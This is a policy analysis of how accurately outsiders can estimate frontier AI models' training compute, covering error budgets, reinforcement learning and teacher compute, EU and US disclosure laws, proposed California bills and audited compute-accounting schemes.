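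## Will outside estimates become more or less accurate?

Unless developers publish more, outside estimates of the training compute of individual closed models will probably become less accurate, even as estimates of companies' total compute improve. How much accuracy is lost will depend on which parts of a model's training compute are growing and how much an error in each part affects the overall estimate.

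### An error budget

A model's training compute has up to three parts:

total = pretraining + reinforcement learning + any teacher compute the count includes

Suppose an outsider knows that pretraining took 1e26 FLOP and believes that reinforcement learning used between 10% and 200% as much, the range Epoch AI gave for GPT-5. The total is then between 1.1e26 and 3e26 FLOP. A guess of 1.8e26 would be off by at most a factor of 1.7.

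If the figure for pretraining could also be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 1.1e25 to 3e27 FLOP, a 270-fold range. That overstates the uncertainty, because the two errors are unlikely to be at their extremes in the same direction. If they are independent, an estimator can combine them by squaring the logarithm of each factor, adding the squares and taking the square root:

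√((log 10)² + (log 1.65)²) ≈ 1.02, which is a factor of about 10.6

Uncertainty about pretraining alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of 10, so not knowing the amount of reinforcement learning adds very little. The table repeats the calculation for other facts that a developer might disclose, assuming that the parameter count and the token count contribute equally to the error in pretraining.

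| What the developer discloses | Remaining error in the total, either way |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Factor of 10.6 |
| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Factor of 10 |
| Active parameters only | Factor of 5.5 |
| Pretraining tokens only | Factor of 5.5 |
| Active parameters and pretraining tokens | Factor of 1.7 |

The missing facts about pretraining therefore cost the most accuracy. Of the two, the parameter count is probably the more valuable, because outsiders tend to have a wider range for it. For GPT-6 Astra, the plausible values spanned a factor of ten for parameters and four for tokens. The parameter count also affects both stages of training:

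total = active parameters × (6 × pretraining tokens + 8 × reinforcement learning tokens)

If an outsider doubles the assumed parameter count, the estimate of total training compute doubles. Doubling the assumed number of reinforcement learning tokens raises the estimate by 20% if reinforcement learning accounts for a fifth of the total, and by 80% if it accounts for four-fifths.

A teacher model's compute can exceed all the other compute in the total. If the teacher took 1e27 FLOP, ten times the student's pretraining, and the count includes it, the total rises to between 1.11e27 and 1.3e27 FLOP. An outsider who didn't know about the teacher would be too low by a factor of between 4 and 10. With the teacher included, going from the lowest to the highest estimate for reinforcement learning raises the total by only 17%. If the student's pretraining turned out to be 1e25 FLOP instead of 1e26,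 the total would fall by 9% to 21%. But outsiders rarely know a teacher's compute any better than a student's, so even after learning that there was a teacher, they may still be wrong by a factor of ten about its pretraining compute.

### Reasons to expect worse estimates

Compute for reinforcement learning has grown faster than any other part of training compute. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that it was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and expected that it could soon make up most of the training compute in frontier models. Outsiders used to be able to make a good estimate from the pretraining inputs alone, but those inputs become less useful as reinforcement learning's share grows.

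Developers also use more compute for work that supports reinforcement learning but that the usual formulas leave out. For Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot had models generate training environments, including tools, tasks and grading rubrics. OpenAI's researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to a "universal verifier", which judged the model's answers. Building a good grader can take a lot of compute, since a developer may have to generate millions of responses to train it.

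The number of possible teachers is growing too. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had three unreleased models between August and November 2026. The latest scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. There is no evidence that Anthropic used any of the three as a teacher, but outsiders can't test them to find out. A student may also learn from several teachers, or from an earlier version of itself, in which case there is no single teacher's training compute to add to the student's.

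Version numbers are a less reliable guide to compute when developers build new models by training older ones further. In backslashN's thread, Nesov guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic now continue pretraining existing models, and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If so, at most one version of each model can have the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the lowest loss for its compute, which is the ratio estimators often assume. Nesov also thinks Claude Opus 5.0 may have taken less compute than the earlier Opus 4.8, in which case an outsider who assumed that a higher number meant more compute would get the order wrong.

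Faster algorithmic progress reduces the accuracy of every method that infers training compute from a model's ability or pretraining loss. The size of the recent acceleration in OpenAI's loss improvements is also uncertain. Radar Digital gives METR's range as four to ten times, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the improvement came from better training methods.

Progress of this kind also makes hardware evidence weaker. Anthropic says it has built a leading model with less than 1e26 FLOP. A site with 100,000 recent Nvidia chips could finish such a run in about 12 days, whereas GPT-4.5 plausibly occupied its site for months. Satellite images can't show what a company did with its chips during a given two weeks.

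Finally, analysts may have many more models to estimate. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI projected over 200 above 1e26 by 2030. Both forecasts may be too high, but even half as many models would take a lot of work to estimate. Analysts will give few of them as much attention as they gave GPT-4.5.

### Reasons to expect better estimates

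As Epoch AI argues, reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing tenfold every few months once it takes up most of the training budget, which grows about fourfold a year. Its growth might slow sooner if developers run short of suitable problems, or if each increase in scale needs too many experiments.

With slower growth, misdating a training run would cause a much smaller error in the compute estimate. A four-month mistake would put the estimate off by a factor of 1.6 instead of ten.

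Epoch AI expected the slowdown by 2026. It assumed that the most compute-intensive reinforcement learning at the time used about as much compute as it had estimated for DeepSeek-R1, but that estimate was 6 to 23 times too high. At the growth rate Epoch AI assumed, correcting the estimate would delay the slowdown by only two to seven months, so the slowdown may well have begun by now.

The argument is about growth, though, and outsiders still wouldn't know what share of a model's training compute goes to reinforcement learning. If that share settled at half, the total would be twice the pretraining compute, and if it settled at nine-tenths, the total would be ten times the pretraining compute. Even if outsiders knew the pretraining compute exactly, this fivefold range would be wider than the one for GPT-5, where reinforcement learning was probably a smaller part of the total.

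Data on chips and spending are improving more reliably, most recently with the quarterly accounts in Anthropic's stock market filing. If other companies divide their spending as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai do, a company's largest model takes between 3% and 18% of a year's R&D compute. An outsider with perfect accounts could then estimate that model's training compute to within a factor of about 2.5 either way, far better than a factor of ten.

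But the largest training run's share of a company's R&D compute may change. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If its largest training run stayed the same size while its R&D compute grew at that rate, the run's share would fall by three-quarters in a year. An estimate based on last year's share would then be four times too high, even if it used accurate spending figures.

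Developers have also begun to disclose a little more. Kaplan wrote that laboratories rarely share data on pretraining loss and that he was publishing Anthropic's to respond in kind to OpenAI, so competition may sometimes encourage disclosure. Publishing the total compute for even one frontier model would help outsiders estimate the compute of others, because estimates from benchmark scores rely on comparisons with recent models of known compute, and there are hardly any at the frontier. Even Anthropic's upper limit led Nesov to change five assumptions about the Opus 4 models.

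Outside estimates seem more likely to become less accurate if outsiders have to rely on hardware, prices and test scores, because better data will mostly improve estimates of each company's total compute, not of the compute used to train a particular model. Disclosure by developers could change this quickly, and the main question is whether anyone will require it.

### What the law makes developers report

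The EU AI Act is the only one of the three main laws that gives regulators access to a model's training compute. Providers of general-purpose models must record the figure in their technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. They must also notify the Commission if the figure exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, but its officials could still know a model's compute far more precisely than outsiders do.

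The authorities must keep this documentation confidential, so the public sees only the summary of training content, which gives the size of the data in broad bands. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk. A model's inclusion on that list would suggest that training it took more than 1e25 FLOP, though the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

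California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They don't have to disclose a model's training compute in any of these documents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and also relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

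Amodei describes both, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency laws and says Anthropic supported all three. The laws have made developers more open about how they manage risk. But outsiders can't even use them to tell which models exceeded 1e26 FLOP, because developers publish similar safety reports for models below the threshold.

A new bill in California would go further. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, and the state could limit the compute a company uses to build more capable models. Focal News'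 *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the bill as aimed at the five fastest-moving laboratories, with limits that the state would adjust every quarter.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | Compute information it requires | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 1e23 FLOP, with more duties above 1e25 | Training compute of each model | Regulators |
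| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 1e26 FLOP | No figure for each model | No one |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of models above 1e26 FLOP | No figure for each model | No one |
| SB 27 (California, proposed) | The largest frontier developers | Monthly division of compute by purpose | The public |

SB 27's reports would help with the company-level part of an estimate. An outsider could subtract the compute used for customers without guessing it from press reports, and would learn the R&D share each month. However, the reports wouldn't divide that share among models. The bill is also at an early stage. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session doesn't begin in earnest until 4 January 2027.

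Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Requiring developers to state training compute in their existing reports would be a small addition, since they already have to work out whether a model crosses the threshold.

### The call for a threshold of 1e25

In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended that the law cover developers above a threshold of 1e25 FLOP only if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic also accepted that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and suggested that lawmakers might eventually set a threshold based on capabilities instead.

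California's AB 1, introduced on the same day as SB 27, would adopt the lower figure. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises AB 1 in *RTFB* as SB 53 with a threshold of 1e25 FLOP, real enforcement and evaluators who work inside the companies. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that AB 1 would cover more companies and more of the model development process.

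David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a cutoff of 1e25 FLOP could impose costs on smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. He compared the cutoff with leading models, which he put at roughly 1e27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His concern is reasonable if compute is the only test, but Anthropic's conditions on revenue and spending would exempt most small companies if lawmakers keep them.

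His comparison looks much weaker. Four days later, Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, were trained with less than 1e26 FLOP. Some leading models may well be near 1e27, but a threshold only slightly below that would miss others that are about as capable. The disagreement also shows how missing data can affect policy, because Sacks based part of his case on an outside figure for leading models that was at least ten times too high for some of them.

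Lawmakers could use thresholds to give the public a rough figure for a model's training compute. Lowering a threshold wouldn't do this by itself, but regulators could publish only the band each model falls in, such as 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP or 1e26 to 1e27. An outsider who guessed the geometric middle of the band, 3.2e25 for the lower one, would be off by a factor of 3.2 at most. That is about as accurate as Epoch AI's highest grade of estimate, and the band would reveal little to competitors about a model's design.

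### The case for publishing compute for each model

Bachler and colleagues want companies to publish how much compute they use to train their models. They argue that AI has improved through both more compute and better methods. More compute requires chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which can take years to build, and local communities or export rules can cause further delays. Better methods don't face those limits. If they are the main cause of progress, AI could improve very quickly and leave governments little time to react.

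They compare this to the Industrial Revolution. An observer at the time who wanted to know how far growth could go needed to know whether people were working more or machines were letting each worker produce more. People could work only so many hours in a day, but machines could keep improving.

Anthropic's statement shows how useful even a rough figure can be. The limit it gives is no higher than the compute that xAI's Grok 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had probably used in early 2025, so know-how must have contributed a great deal to the models that advanced the frontier in 2026. A figure for each model would allow the same comparison with every release.

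Publishing training compute wouldn't fully show how much of a model's improvement came from better methods and how much from more chips. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a model's training compute doesn't include those experiments. A company could use ten times as much compute to discover a more efficient method, then report less training compute for its next model. Readers would credit the improvement to better methods, even though finding them had taken more chips. Companies would also have to publish their total R&D compute for readers to separate the two causes properly.

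The main practical objection is that companies would count FLOP differently. A reader, Kevin Lacker, raised it in a comment on Ritchie's shorter version of the argument. Lacker added that a FLOP on an A100, a chip from 2020, isn't worth the same as one on Nvidia's newer NVL72, a rack that links 72 chips.

The newer rack does the same arithmetic faster and more cheaply, and its chips exchange data more quickly, so the point about chips is true of cost and time. But a count of operations is meant to exclude these differences, much as a distance in kilometres is the same by car or on foot. If a newer chip uses lower-precision numbers, a developer can state the precision next to the total.

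Different counting rules are a bigger problem, because including a teacher model's compute can multiply a model's total by ten or more. Agreeing on one rule could take years. Companies could instead publish separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and name any base model or teacher, so that readers could add up the parts they needed. This would reveal more to competitors than a single total, so companies might prefer to agree on a rule.

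OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company wanted to "really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent", and Amodei wrote that month that the public deserves to know what is going on. Neither was speaking specifically about training compute. Ritchie says the companies could publish the figures by the end of the day, but they may still think it would hurt them too much competitively.

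### Logged and audited compute accounts

A published figure is only useful if people can trust it. Training compute is well suited to checking because, as Epoch AI notes, developers allocate it roughly in advance and auditors can examine it afterwards. But outsiders have limited access to the information they would need. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the limits METR faced when it prepared a report on risks at several AI companies. Each question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI, so METR couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Before publication, the companies could also redact anything they had shared.

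Cotra would prefer a system in which outsiders can see nearly everything a company's own researchers can, but expects the world to settle for a more limited one based on outside audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to employees'. These evaluators could probably find out how much compute a model took to train, but their agreement with the company would determine whether they could publish the figure.

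*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of everything its chips do, measured in GPU-hours. An entry for research would record who ran the job, the type of chip, the time window, the code and the datasets, and would link to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. An entry for a model answering requests would record the model, the number of tokens it processed and whether the company later trained on the output.

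The company would then convert all the hours to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose with the help of AI. It would publish the result about every two weeks. In one example, capabilities R&D takes 64% of the compute, serving customers takes 19%, and safeguards and other research take 4% each. Another 7% is idle, and 2% serves customers but also produces text that the company trains on. The company would also publish its conversion rates, an estimate of its errors, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

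Dean and Larsen want companies to include these reports in their SB 53 frameworks at first, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry real penalties. They think a chief executive who has to sign such a report will want to be sure it is true. They concede that their basic system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. A company could run work on outside computers that never appear in the log, or label capabilities research as something else. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

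That 6% applies to how a company divides its compute among purposes, so it can't be compared with the 30% the Commission allows for one model or with Epoch AI's factor of 31. The published categories, like Anthropic's allocation figures, don't separate one model from another.

An auditor with access to the database could make a much better estimate. The code, datasets and time window would identify the pretraining run, and the rollout entries would show which model generated them. Converting the hours to FLOP would still require a utilisation figure. If the auditor had to assume one from the usual ranges, the result could be off by a factor of about 1.3 for pretraining and 2 for reinforcement learning. The company's own performance measurements would reduce both errors. The company would therefore have the records for a good estimate, and would need one more calculation to publish a total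 for each model.

Even an error of 6% could hide a large training run if the 6% is a share of all the company's compute. Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 would have bought at most about 6e27 FLOP, and 6% of that is 3.6e26, more than three times the limit Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. To rule out an undisclosed run of that size, auditors would have to trace the largest jobs one by one and check for computers outside the log, because the overall percentages could look right even if the run were missing.
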